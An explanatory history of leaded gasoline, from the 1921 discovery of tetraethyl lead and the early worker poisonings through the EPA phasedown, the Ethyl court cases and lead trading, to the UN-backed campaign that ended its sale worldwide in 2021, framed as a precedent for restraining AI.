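# The phaseout of leaded gasoline as a precedent for restraining AI

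## Why was lead put in gasoline, and why did the early warnings fail?

Leaded gasoline is motor fuel containing a small amount of a lead compound, usually tetraethyl lead (TEL), to stop the engine from knocking. It went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923. Within a few years nearly all American gasoline contained lead, and most of the world followed. Doctors objected from the start to spreading a known poison along roads, but the United States did not begin to restrict leaded gasoline until the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite the case in asking whether anyone can withdraw a harmful technology once it is in common use.

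### Knock and the cure for it

A gasoline engine draws fuel and air into a cylinder, squeezes the mixture with a piston, lights it with a spark and pushes out the burnt gas. The harder the squeeze, the more work the engine gets from each gallon. In the 1910s, knock limited how hard an engine could squeeze the mixture. Knock happens when part of the mixture burns too early or much too fast, which wastes power and can damage the engine. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors (GM), told a federal conference in May 1925 that the abnormal burn ran sixty or seventy times faster than a normal one. Each knock also heated the cylinder walls, which made the next knock more likely. Engineers now express a fuel's resistance to knock as its octane rating, named after iso-octane, the reference fuel.

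Kettering gave the job of finding a cure for engine knock to Thomas Midgley, a young mechanical engineer. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) reconstructs the search from Midgley's files. It began in 1916 with a mistaken theory. Kettering knew of a small red flower that bloomed in the Ohio snow, and he wondered whether red fuel might absorb heat better. Nobody had any dye to hand, so a chemist found some iodine instead, and it reduced the knock. The red dye they tried later did nothing. Aniline worked in 1919 and selenium in 1921, but both stank. Midgley then used a chart of the elements on a pegboard to test them by group, and the results pointed toward the heavy ones. On December 9, 1921, his team put tetraethyl lead (TEL) into a one-cylinder test engine and the knock disappeared. Two to four grams of TEL per gallon of gasoline were enough to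 prevent it.

A molecule of TEL is a lead atom with four ethyl groups attached, which let it dissolve in gasoline. In a hot cylinder it breaks apart and forms lead compounds that interrupt the chemical chain reactions behind knock. At first the lead burned to lead oxide, which fouled the spark plugs. The GM team therefore added a bromine compound that turned the lead into lead bromide, which left the engine with the exhaust and ended up in the street.

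A penny's worth of tetraethyl lead (TEL) could treat a gallon of gasoline. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), Midgley calculated in March 1923 that GM could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in August 1924 to sell the additive under the brand name Ethyl, which didn't mention lead. The chemical company DuPont, which owned more than a third of GM, made most of the additive.

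### Deaths in the plants

Physicians had described lead poisoning in miners, printers and painters for centuries, and Alice Hamilton's survey of Illinois industry had found more than 500 cases. Chemists had also warned GM about TEL. Charles Kraus, who had worked on it for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". Late in 1922 the Public Health Service wrote to ask whether leaded gasoline might be a serious menace to the public. Midgley replied that GM had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales began about a month later.

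Making tetraethyl lead, the gasoline additive, was more dangerous than selling it. Workers had to open the reaction vessels between batches and used shovels and boots to press half-molten lead through grates. Men began to die in September 1923 at GM's plant in Dayton and DuPont's in southern New Jersey. Then, in October 1924, five died within a week at a new Standard Oil unit in Bayway, New Jersey. The victims hallucinated winged insects and snatched at them, and some left the plant in straitjackets. Counts differ. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had studied war gases and car exhaust, spoke in 1925 of 11 to 15 deaths and 50 to 100 other poisonings. Kovarik gives seven deaths at Bayway, ten at DuPont and at least two in Dayton.

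Midgley met the press in New York, poured a liquid he said was the additive over his hands, and claimed the workers had been injured because they ignored instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales anyway. New York's ban lasted more than three years.

These men died of acute poisoning by concentrated TEL, a fat-soluble liquid that enters through the skin and lungs and attacks the brain. The illness was unfamiliar, and Midgley admitted that the usual signs of lead poisoning appeared only after a man was seriously ill. Pedestrians and garage workers faced a different hazard, ordinary lead dust from exhaust, taken in a little at a time over years. The companies correctly insisted that the two hazards were different. Engineers could protect workers from the concentrate with enclosed machinery and ventilation, and DuPont reported that its rebuilt plant had run for several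 weeks in 1925 without any worker showing symptoms. Hamilton and Henderson worried more about the dust, for which nobody had a comparable remedy.

### The fuel the companies already had

Midgley's own files show that he knew of an alternative to TEL when he told a meeting of chemists in April 1925 that it was, so far as science knew, "the only material available" for the job. In October 1921 he had driven a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on gasoline containing 30 percent alcohol, and he had praised the fuel to engineers there. "Unquestionably alcohol is the fuel of the future," he wrote to Kettering in May 1922, five months after the discovery of TEL. Kovarik (2003), in the conference paper *ETHYL*, equates three grams of TEL in a gallon of fuel with about a pint and a half of ethanol (drinking alcohol). Blends with benzene, a coal product, also worked. In a September 1925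 letter to Kettering, Standard Oil's Frank Howard rated them equal or superior to leaded fuel.

Ethanol had real drawbacks. Prohibition made it hard to obtain even for laboratory tests. Around 1921 Kettering put the country's entire output of industrial alcohol at less than 4 percent of fuel demand, so a nationwide blend of 15 to 20 percent would have needed at least four times that output. DuPont estimated that ethanol would use more than half the grain and sugar crop, but this assumed that ethanol would replace gasoline altogether. The British researcher Eugene Ormandy thought 5 percent of the American grain crop would supply a blend. The industry could have argued honestly that the alternatives to lead were bulkier, probably more expensive and not yet ready at scale, but its spokesmen claimed that there were no alternatives.

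The industries behind leaded gasoline have rejected this history, calling the accounts by Kovarik and the journalist Jamie Kitman a "distorted interpretation" of events and documents long in the public record. Kovarik answers that almost none of the original papers were public until 1991, when some of Midgley's files were released. He adds that a lawsuit produced tens of thousands more in 2002, but a court sealed them at the industry's request. The dispute hardly affects the history of the alternatives to lead, since Midgley had discussed alcohol openly with other engineers in 1921 and 1922. It matters more for motive, because historians still lack the laboratory notebooks and the minutes of Ethyl's board, and any account of what the directors privately believed relies on fragmentary evidence.

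### One day in Washington

The first federal study of leaded exhaust failed to reassure critics. The Bureau of Mines ran it on animals, under a contract that let GM control the release of the results, and Hamilton complained that the bureau had kept the cages too well ventilated for lead dust to build up. In early May 1925 *The World*, a New York newspaper, reported that criticism from Henderson and others might push the Public Health Service into its own inquiry. Ethyl suspended sales on May 5. On May 20 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, gathered companies, doctors and labor representatives in Washington. He opened by telling them that no federal law let his agency control the sale of TEL, even if the conference found it harmful.

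From measurements of carbon monoxide in New York, Henderson estimated that a man in heavy traffic would inhale half a milligram of lead in ten hours, and a garage worker several times more, if all the lead left the engine. He considered one milligram a day almost certain to cause poisoning. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's school of public health, thought there was clearly a hazard, but that nobody knew how large it was. He added that most people harmed by lead never develop the textbook signs, only vague ill health that doctors overlook, a point that took decades to be widely understood. Hamilton accepted that a factory could be policed. "But how are you going to control the whole country?" she asked, and urged the chemists to find something else.

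Howard, speaking for the companies, called TEL an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of gasoline go 50 percent further. Geologists at the time expected American oil to run out within decades. He argued that giving up TEL because some animals had died in experiments would be a blunder. Other witnesses also supported the companies' case. A Navy officer called it the only satisfactory aviation fuel he could get, and health officers in Cleveland and Cincinnati said they had looked for sick filling-station workers and found none.

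Much of the day's debate was about who had to produce the evidence. Joseph Aub, a Harvard specialist in lead, calculated that treating all the gasoline the country burned would release 50,000 tons of lead a year. He wanted TEL kept off the market until it was shown to be safe, while Howard wanted proof of harm before it was withdrawn. The conference avoided choosing between these positions. Two New York health experts moved that sales stop until a committee had reported, but the final resolution only endorsed Ethyl's voluntary suspension as wise. It also asked for a committee of seven experts and an investigation paid for entirely with public money.

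### Two hundred and fifty-two men

The committee had about seven months. Its staff examined 252 men, divided into five groups, in southwestern Ohio, where drivers had used leaded gasoline longest. The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) reports the results.

| Group | Men | Exposure | Lead in feces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers, unleaded fuel | Small amounts |
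| B | 77 | Drivers, leaded fuel | Practically the same as A |
| C | 21 | Garage and fuel workers, unleaded fuel | Slightly more |
| D | 57 | Garage and fuel workers, leaded fuel | More again; 15 percent had at least 0.3 mg per gram of ash |
| E | 61 | Workers in two plants with heavy lead dust | Over 80 percent had more than 0.3 mg per gram of ash |

The study was careful for its day. Most of the examiners did not know which group each man was in, and the results from the lead workers in Group E showed that the tests could detect poisoning. The garage men who handled leaded fuel had more lead and more of the speckled red blood cells associated with it, but the doctors found no recognizable illness among them. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided that states regulated it.

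Every subject was an adult man, and the median exposure was about two years. The committee looked for recognizable symptoms, the kind of test that Edsall, one of its members, had warned against in May. The members seem to have known they had settled little. They wrote that longer experience might show that even this slight storage of lead led to poisoning or chronic disease, and they urged Cumming to ask Congress for money to continue the investigation.

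No independent research followed for about forty years. The Public Health Service initially had no money for the subject, so the Bureau of Mines did the first study. The Service also had no power over sales, and the regulations it proposed to the states in 1926 made Ethyl, the additive's distributor, responsible for monitoring the men who mixed it into gasoline. Ethyl would select at least 40 of them, have them examined and send the results to the Surgeon General. The company had the money, the exposed workers and a scientist already in place.

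### Kehoe's threshold

Robert Kehoe was a young physiologist in Cincinnati when GM asked him in 1924 to investigate the poisonings at Dayton. He became Ethyl's medical director while also holding a university chair and running the Kettering Laboratory. The lead industry was still paying for his research in the 1960s. A Public Health Service official later said it was unusual for one small group to do all the work on a medical question.

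According to Kovarik, Kehoe argued that people absorb lead naturally from food and water and always have; it "went back to Adam", he liked to say. He held that the body excretes about as much lead as it takes in, so lead does no harm below a certain concentration, and that the public was far below that threshold. He looked for the threshold by having volunteers eat or breathe measured doses for months, sometimes years. This work produced the figures of 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults and 60 for children, the levels at which a doctor could expect to see symptoms.

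At the 1925 conference, Kehoe promised that the company would stop selling leaded gasoline as soon as anyone showed an actual hazard. Until then, he argued, nobody should throw so useful a product "into the discard on the basis of opinions". This rule let the company keep selling the product while its own medical director did most of the research into its dangers. The rule held until 1976, when a federal appeals court accepted that regulators need not wait for proof of actual harm.

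The weakness in Kehoe's evidence was already visible in 1925. He had compared men exposed to leaded gasoline with men from an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold it. To his surprise, the unexposed men also had lead in their excreta, in amounts so similar that he saw no sign that the exposed men had absorbed more. The lead specialists present objected at once. Aub had found no lead in the excreta of normal people in New England, and had found it in only seven of the bones he analyzed from 26 amputations. Edsall said that Kehoe had overlooked some exposure or made a technical error, and that the results could not stand. The control animals in Kehoe's laboratory had also absorbed lead, from returned cans of additive stored nearby.

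But the government's own chemists then found traces of lead in ten laboratory workers with no known exposure, and the committee wrote of lead in "what might be called normal feces". Once lead was considered normal, it was easy to call it natural. If everyone in a comparison group already carries lead from paint, pipes or factory dust, the comparison can show only what gasoline adds, not the effects of the lead already in their bodies.

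Kovarik once called the Cincinnati data "probably fabricated", but his 2005 article does not repeat the charge. Kehoe's reasoning was flawed even if the data were real. His volunteers may well have shown no symptoms, but he mistook the lack of signs a doctor could see for a lack of harm. He also assumed that typical lead levels were natural.

### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology with no background in medicine, distinguished typical lead levels from natural ones. He was calculating the age of the earth from the decay of uranium into lead, but his samples kept picking up stray lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair. Once he had built a laboratory clean enough to keep it out, he could see that earlier researchers had mistaken contamination for the natural background level.

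In 1965 Patterson set out the implications in the *Archives of Environmental Health*. He wrote that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He estimated that an American absorbed about 20 micrograms a day from food, compared with about one in an uncontaminated world. He called Kehoe's threshold an opinion "unsupported by any evidence" and said the public was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Greenland snow already showed a substantial rise in lead over recent decades. Later work on Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment confirmed the pattern, finding far more lead in the upper layers than in those from before the industrial revolution. In April 1968 Patterson put the question to general readers in *Scientist and Citizen*, under the title "Lead in the Modern Environment. How Much Is Natural?"

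Kehoe had reviewed the 1965 paper before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" and recommended printing the article so that others could demolish it. Both men testified in the summer of 1966 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said his results definitively showed that leaded gasoline posed no public health problem, so the senators had no need to consider alternatives. Patterson attacked the health agencies for working with industry to decide whether the public was in danger, which he called "a direct abrogation and violation" of their duties. By Kovarik's account, Patterson lost his research funding because of this stand, and nearly lost his job after oil-industry members of Caltech's board of visitors pressed his dean to dismiss him. Other funders kept his work going.

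Kehoe's side could still point out that Patterson's finding, that people carried far more lead than their ancestors, did not prove that anyone was ill. The industry could also cite a government survey of three cities, published in 1965, that found no significant threat of lead intoxication and put blood lead within the accepted range, which came largely from Kehoe.

Detecting harm at ordinary doses required studying children with measures more sensitive than a medical examination. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behavior problems in 20 children who had survived lead poisoning. The industry offered him research money, then threatened to sue when he refused it, and the work stopped. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman collected baby teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren, because teeth preserve a record of past exposure that blood does not. After he adjusted for family circumstances,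 every measure of school performance fell as the lead in the teeth rose, though none of these children would have looked sick to doctors in 1925. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, later described the two men as representing the public health and industrial outlooks in an 80-year contest over lead. Kehoe's threshold for a child had been 60 micrograms per deciliter of blood. American health authorities set the level of concern at 40 in 1972, 25 in 1985, and 10 soon after 1990.

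## How did the United States remove lead from gasoline?

In December 1970 Congress gave the federal government the power over gasoline additives that the Surgeon General had lacked in 1925. Under the amended Clean Air Act, the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict an additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare" or if they would seriously impair a pollution-control device that was in general use or soon would be. EPA had little trouble showing that lead ruined such a device, but it needed more than five years of rulemaking and litigation to establish that it could restrict lead to protect health.

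### Unleaded fuel for new cars

The same law ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in the exhaust of 1975 models by 90 percent, and to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. The industry responded with the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that turns these gases into less harmful ones on a chemically active surface. Lead from the fuel stops this surface from working, so in January 1973 the EPA ordered every station selling at least 200,000 gallons a year to offer an unleaded grade by July 1974.

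Oil companies sued, but in *Amoco Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld nearly all of the rule. The judges found that making gasoline without lead was neither difficult nor very expensive. The companies' main worry was the cost of cleaning or replacing pipes and tanks that decades of leaded fuel had contaminated. By then EPA had relaxed the 1975 exhaust standards so that California was the only state where every new car would need a catalytic converter. But GM, which had brought leaded gasoline to market fifty years earlier, was building cars that needed unleaded, and its president told a Senate subcommittee that the company might put converters in all its cars.

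Each new car with a catalytic converter reduced demand for leaded fuel, regardless of what its owner thought about lead. The change was slow at first, and about 90 percent of American gasoline still contained lead in 1976. By the early 1980s, however, gasoline lead had fallen by about 80 percent, according to *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003). The paper attributes about 36 percent of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons of lead, to the limits on refineries. Most of the rest came from the replacement of old cars. Regulation was partly responsible for that reduction too, because the exhaust standards had led carmakers to install converters in new cars.

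The phaseout was weakest at filling stations, where drivers could put leaded gasoline in cars that needed unleaded. New cars had narrow fuel inlets that only an unleaded nozzle would fit, but leaded gasoline cost about seven cents a gallon less, and some drivers got around the restriction. EPA (1985) estimated that 16 percent of vehicles that needed unleaded fuel were running on leaded.

### The health rule

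EPA first proposed a health rule in February 1972, naming a concentration of airborne lead above which it said the public was in danger. Other government departments attacked the science. In January 1973 the agency gave up looking for a threshold and argued that gasoline was adding to a total burden of lead that was already too high in many city children. It still had no final rule that October, when a court ordered it to decide within 30 days in a lawsuit brought by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

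EPA (1973) announced on November 28 that refineries would have to reduce their average to 1.7 grams of lead per gallon by July 1975 and lower it each year after that, reaching 0.5 grams by 1979. Gasoline at the time contained two to three grams. EPA put the cost at less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. The average covered all the gasoline a refinery made, including unleaded, so a company could comply partly by making more unleaded, which new cars needed anyway.

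Ethyl, DuPont, other additive makers and a refiners' association challenged the rule. They argued that "will endanger" required proof that gasoline lead "in and of itself" caused actual harm. Kehoe had asked for a similar standard of proof in 1925, and the companies now said Congress had written it into law.

A three-judge panel set the rule aside by two votes to one in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter. Judge Malcolm Wilkey thought it "preposterous" to ignore the lead people got from other sources, but he held that EPA must show that gasoline added a "measurable increment" of lead to the body and that this increment caused a significant health hazard. He saw no real difference between assessing a risk and finding a fact.

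All nine judges of the D.C. Circuit then reheard the case, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, and in March 1976 they reversed the panel by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright's majority opinion began with the ordinary meaning of "endanger". A hurricane endangers a town even if it turns away, so a law about danger must allow action before anyone is hurt. Ethyl's fallback argument was that harm must at least be probable. Wright answered that danger depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so a rule could be justified by a small chance of grave injury or a larger chance of a lesser one. EPA could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", but it could reason from incomplete evidence.

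He used an example to answer the demand for proof that gasoline alone caused harm. If food accounted for 30 micrograms of lead in every 100 grams of a person's blood, and air for another 30, neither amount would be dangerous by itself by the standards of 1976, but the total of 60 would be. If regulators had to judge each source separately, they could hardly ever act against any of them. EPA was entitled to start with gasoline because it was the easiest large source to reduce.

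The evidence that lead in the air raised lead in people's blood was mixed. A survey of seven cities had found no link between the two. New Yorkers breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less in their blood. EPA answered that differences in diet could hide the effect, and that within each metropolitan area, city residents had more lead in their blood than suburban residents. In another study, women who lived 3.7 meters from a highway averaged 23.1 micrograms, against about 17.5 for women living at least 38 meters away. Researchers had also kept volunteer prisoners in a chamber with very high levels of airborne lead, and in 18 weeks their average blood lead rose from about 20 micrograms to 37. EPA even used Kehoe's measurements to estimate how much lead in the air would bring an adult to its warning level of 40 micrograms. Wright conceded that the court might well have upheld a decision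 not to regulate lead based on the same 10,000 pages of evidence.

The dissenters' best points concerned how EPA reached its decision. Every other department that commented on its first two health papers had disagreed with them. Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, saw "no firm evidence at this time" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. EPA then brought in new studies and published its third health paper on the same day as the final rule, so outsiders had little chance to criticize the evidence. In May 1973 a team in Newark reported no significant link between traffic and the lead in children's blood, but by November it had added more children and found a significant link. Judge George MacKinnon blamed the court's own 30-day deadline for the haste and wanted to send the rule back for proper comment.

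The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) doubted that the haste had hurt the companies much, because their objections to the old studies applied equally to the new ones. It also defended EPA's preference for studies that found a link, because the many other influences on blood lead levels can easily hide a real effect. That defense is fair for the seven cities but weak for Newark, because adding subjects after a negative result can produce a link by chance. However, the Newark work supported only EPA's secondary argument, about children swallowing dust, and the argument about inhaled lead did not depend on it.

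The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. In 1977 Congress wrote Wright's reading into the statute by changing the test to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. EPA applied that test to greenhouse gases from vehicles in 2009 and withdrew the resulting finding in February 2026 (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). The program reports that 24 states challenged the withdrawal in March. In April a group of state attorneys general complained, much as the dissenters had in 1976, that EPA had relied on analyses done after public comment closed.

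### From delay to a ban

EPA had won its case, but it repeatedly postponed the limits, and they took effect only in October 1979.

| Date | Main federal limit |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 grams per gallon, averaged over all gasoline |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per leaded gallon |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per leaded gallon |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per leaded gallon |
| January 1996 | No leaded fuel for road vehicles |

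Refineries that increased their unleaded output could use 0.8 grams for the first year, and the smallest could use up to 2.65 grams until 1983. In 1981 the Reagan administration set up a task force to cut regulation, and EPA began to consider relaxing the limits further. Additive makers said the rules were pointless because lead was disappearing anyway. Public health officials and EPA's own staff objected. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) sent the toxicologist Ellen Silbergeld to testify that even low exposures could do serious damage. New evidence from the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, made the plan harder to defend, and in 1982 EPA tightened the rules instead.

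The new limit of 1.1 grams per gallon applied only to leaded gasoline, while the old limit of 0.5 grams was an average across all gasoline, including unleaded. Under the old limit, refineries could put more lead in each leaded gallon as their sales of unleaded grew. The new limit prevented this, even though the figure was higher.

The oil industry was also no longer united. Without lead, a refinery needs another source of octane. It can buy additives or install equipment that rearranges the molecules in gasoline into forms that resist knock. Several large refiners had already paid for such equipment. At first they joined the rest of the industry in asking for repeal of the lead limits, but then they saw that repeal would leave them with the cost of the equipment while competitors went on using cheap lead. They came to favor keeping the limits and ending the exemptions for small refineries.

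Small refiners had less of the equipment and paid more to add it. Many existed because of the oil controls of the 1970s, which had favored small plants and helped raise the number of refineries from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981. They lost that protection the same year the argument over lead resumed. Newell and Rogers write that by the mid-1980s only small refineries and additive makers still opposed the phasedown.

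### Trading lead on paper

The 1982 rules gave small refiners some relief by letting one refinery's low lead use offset another's high use. Suppose two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline in a quarter. Under the limit of 1.1 grams per gallon, each may use 110 million grams of lead. The first uses 130 million grams and the second uses 90 million, so the first pays the second to accept 20 million grams of its lead on paper. Both then report 110 million grams and comply. No lead changes hands, and the total is the same as if both had used exactly the limit. Before 1985 the price was typically under a cent a gram, so the deal would have cost the first refinery less than $200,000, or less than a fifth of a cent per gallon.

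In 1985 EPA added banking. A refinery that used less lead than its limit that year could save the difference to use or sell until the end of 1987. Banking rewarded companies for cutting early and gave slower ones time to install equipment before they had to meet the 0.1-gram limit. EPA gave no credit for going below 0.1 grams because it feared that older engines needed that much lead to protect their exhaust valve seats from wear.

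Refiners used both schemes heavily. Traded rights rose from about 7 percent of the lead in use in 1983 to more than half in 1987, and companies banked 10.6 billion grams. EPA had predicted that banking 9.1 billion grams, the most it expected, would save $226 million, so the actual savings were probably larger. The economists Robert Hahn and Gordon Hester estimated that the whole program saved hundreds of millions of dollars, but they relied on anecdotal prices because EPA never collected full figures.

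Cheating was common, some of it by businesses that EPA had not expected to regulate. A service station that mixed alcohol into leaded gasoline lowered the lead in each gallon, which earned it rights it could sell. About 300 of these blenders were reporting trades at the start of 1985 and about 600 a year later, compared with some 250 ordinary refineries. Their error-filled reports overwhelmed EPA's computer system. Other firms claimed rights for gasoline they had never made, and a false right could pass through several owners before anyone noticed. EPA issued 71 violation notices through 1986, then began auditing suspects and proposed penalties of more than $54 million in 1987 alone. Newell and Rogers think a fixed allowance for each refinery, or a ban on outsiders, would have prevented much of the trouble.

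### Blood, teeth and costs

A national health survey from 1976 to 1980 gave regulators the evidence that the judges in *Ethyl* had lacked. It measured lead in the blood of a representative sample of nearly 10,000 Americans. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1983 that the average had fallen by about 37 percent over the four years, in parallel with the lead in gasoline. The companies had maintained that gasoline contributed little to lead in the blood. Such a correlation can mislead when other sources of lead are changing too, but the fall appeared across ages, races and both sexes.

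There was a separate dispute over whether the remaining lead did any harm, and much of it concerned Needleman's 1979 study of lead in children's teeth. He gave detailed tests to 58 of the children with high lead and 100 with low lead. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on an intelligence test after he adjusted for other differences. Critics, including the psychologist Claire Ernhart, said he had left out too many children and had not properly separated the effect of lead from that of family background. In 1983 an expert committee convened by EPA concluded that his results neither supported nor refuted the idea that low exposures harm children. Needleman reanalyzed the data and still found an association between higher lead and lower scores.

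In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused Needleman of misconduct. Both had been expert witnesses for companies in a lead pollution case. A University of Pittsburgh hearing board cleared him the next year, although it criticized his published account of how he had chosen the children for his study. The finding no longer depends on that study. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children in total, and found that IQ scores fell by about seven points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per deciliter.

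By the mid-1980s EPA was also trying to estimate the damage in dollars. Lead use was falling more slowly than EPA had forecast in 1982, partly because some drivers put leaded fuel in new cars. The agency's economists compared the costs and benefits of a limit of 0.1 grams. These are their main estimates for 1986, in 1983 dollars.

| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59 | 5,897 |
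| Car maintenance and fuel economy | 1,101 |
| Children's medical care and remedial teaching | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Cost of refining | 608 |

The estimated benefits of EPA's limit on lead in gasoline were almost thirteen times the costs. Three-quarters of those benefits came from lower blood pressure, for which the evidence was newest and EPA was still asking for comments in 1985. Without them, the ratio was about three to one. Lead compounds corrode spark plugs and exhaust systems, and the savings on cars alone exceeded the cost of refining, so even someone who rejected all the medical evidence had reason to support the limit. The estimate of benefits to children is probably too low because it leaves out any losses later in life. Wilson (1985), in *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*, reported that EPA expected the limit to spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986.

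The same economists found that a complete ban in 1988 would also pay for itself. EPA held back because it was concerned about older engines. Congress banned leaded fuel for road vehicles through the Clean Air Act, and the ban took effect in January 1996. By then leaded fuel made up 0.6 percent of gasoline sales, according to EPA (1996), and the lead in American children's blood had fallen by 70 percent. Aircraft, racing cars, farm machines and boats could still use leaded fuel.

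Refiners replaced most of the lost octane by changing how they processed oil. Additives supplied about a third of it in the last stage of the phasedown, and methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE) was one of the most important. MTBE dissolves readily in water, and it spread from leaking underground tanks into wells. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, closed wells that had supplied about half of the city's water, and the state later banned the additive. By then, refiners were using much of the MTBE to meet later clean-air rules that required more oxygen in gasoline. Before EPA could prohibit an additive, the Clean Air Act required it to check that a substitute would be no more dangerous. But EPA was only limiting lead, as the court had noted in *Ethyl*, so on its face the requirement did not apply.

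## Why did the rest of the world take until 2021?

When the American ban took effect in January 1996, more than half the gasoline sold in the world still contained lead. By 2007 the share was negligible, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*, but the last country did not stop selling leaded gasoline until 2021.

### The order in which countries stopped

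Japan was the first country to phase out leaded gasoline. National Geographic dates its ban to 1980, Fuels & Lubes to 1983 and Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* to 1986. These dates may mark different end points, because less than 3 percent of Japanese gasoline contained lead by 1981. Austria, Canada, Slovakia, Denmark and Sweden came next. Germany finished in 1996, the same year as the United States, and the European Union in 2000. By the early 2000s, China, India, Thailand, Vietnam, the Philippines and all of Central America had also stopped using leaded gasoline.

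Rich countries had an extra reason to phase out leaded gasoline, because lead damages the catalytic converters in their new cars. Poorer countries with older cars had fewer converters to protect. In 2002 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) still counted 117 countries using leaded gasoline, according to UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign*. But countries that started late tended to finish quickly, often by making one very large cut within two years, because they could copy methods that others had already tested.

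### What held the late countries back

A country that imported its gasoline could switch within weeks by ordering unleaded and flushing its tanks and pipes. A country with its own refinery had to replace the octane that lead had supplied. Complex refineries had several ways to do this, but skimming refineries, the simplest plants, do little more than distill, clean and blend crude oil, so they had fewer options and higher costs. EPA's *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2011), an evaluation by outside consultants, cites studies from the 1990s that put the cost of switching at one to three US cents per liter. By 2011 estimates ranged from less than a tenth of a cent to two cents. The benefits were much larger, but a government with an old state refinery had to pay for new equipment immediately, while many of the benefits would come years later, as children grew up.

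Many officials also did not know what lead was doing to their own people, or how to remove it from gasoline. In a guide for foreign governments, EPA listed uncertainty about alternatives to lead, costs, refineries and cars among the main obstacles. EPA added that many governments had already decided to give up lead but were unsure how.

The most persistent worry was that unleaded fuel would wear out the valve seats of old engines. The EPA had shared this worry in 1985. By the 2000s many countries had switched, and the people running the international campaign considered the danger largely a myth, but they still had to argue the point in country after country.

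### A campaign without a treaty

The Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles (PCFV) began at the UN's Johannesburg summit on sustainable development in September 2002. Its founders included the US government, UNEP, the Natural Resources Defense Council and several oil companies. Some of them were frustrated with treaties, which took years to negotiate and which governments might then fail to carry out. Any organization that supported the PCFV's mission could join for free, and more than 100 did. Decisions required consensus. A small UNEP office in Nairobi, called the Clearing House, organized the work. The donors included ExxonMobil and Afton Chemical, a sister company of Ethyl. Afton sells MMT, a manganese additive that can replace lead. Some members wanted the PCFV to examine the health risks of such substitutes, but it kept its focus on lead.

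The lead campaign cost about $6 million between 2002 and 2011, not counting members' time and travel or refineries' spending. The money paid for workshops, technical advice and small local contracts, which the Clearing House usually kept to $35,000 or less to avoid paperwork. It was far too little to rebuild the world's old refineries. The PCFV could send experts to study a plant's options, and in 2009 it listed one country where money for a refinery upgrade was available.

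The PCFV had no power to punish anyone. Its members decided against official inspections because they thought these would discourage governments from joining. A country counted as "unleaded" when its government sent a letter saying so, and the Clearing House compared these letters with a commercial fuel database and a limited number of samples. The PCFV put pressure on governments mainly by showing a map at meetings of which countries had switched. One official told EPA's evaluators that his country had hurried because it did not want to be the last in its region.

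### Sub-Saharan Africa, 2001 to 2006

The method worked best in sub-Saharan Africa. In mid-2001, 48 of the region's 49 countries still sold leaded gasoline. The exception was Sudan, which had never used lead and sold low-octane fuel instead. That June, more than a year before the PCFV existed, the World Bank, EPA, UNEP and others held a conference in Dakar, Senegal, where delegates from 25 countries declared their support for ending leaded gasoline by 2005. "Before [Dakar] we hadn't taken it seriously at all," one African participant later told the evaluators.

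Groups of neighboring countries then met to plan the change, and the PCFV took over much of the support. Officials had often seen American figures on lead in children's blood, but some wanted local evidence. In Kenya the Clearing House paid for blood lead tests in and around Nairobi and in rural areas. A quarter of the people tested had more than 10 micrograms per deciliter, the level at which the World Health Organization recommended action, and most of that group lived in Nairobi. The PCFV also trained 346 filling-station attendants in Kenya's four largest cities and ran a campaign on radio, television and in newspapers. By the end of 2005 all 49 countries had stopped refining and importing leaded gasoline, according to EPA's fact sheet *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2007).

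It is harder to say how much of this the campaign caused. David and Hazel Todd, consultants hired by UNEP's evaluation office, estimated in 2010 that without the PCFV the region would have needed ten years instead of five. They called this estimate "very conservative" because so little had happened before Dakar. But they also wrote that it was "not possible" to attribute the phaseout to UNEP or the PCFV.

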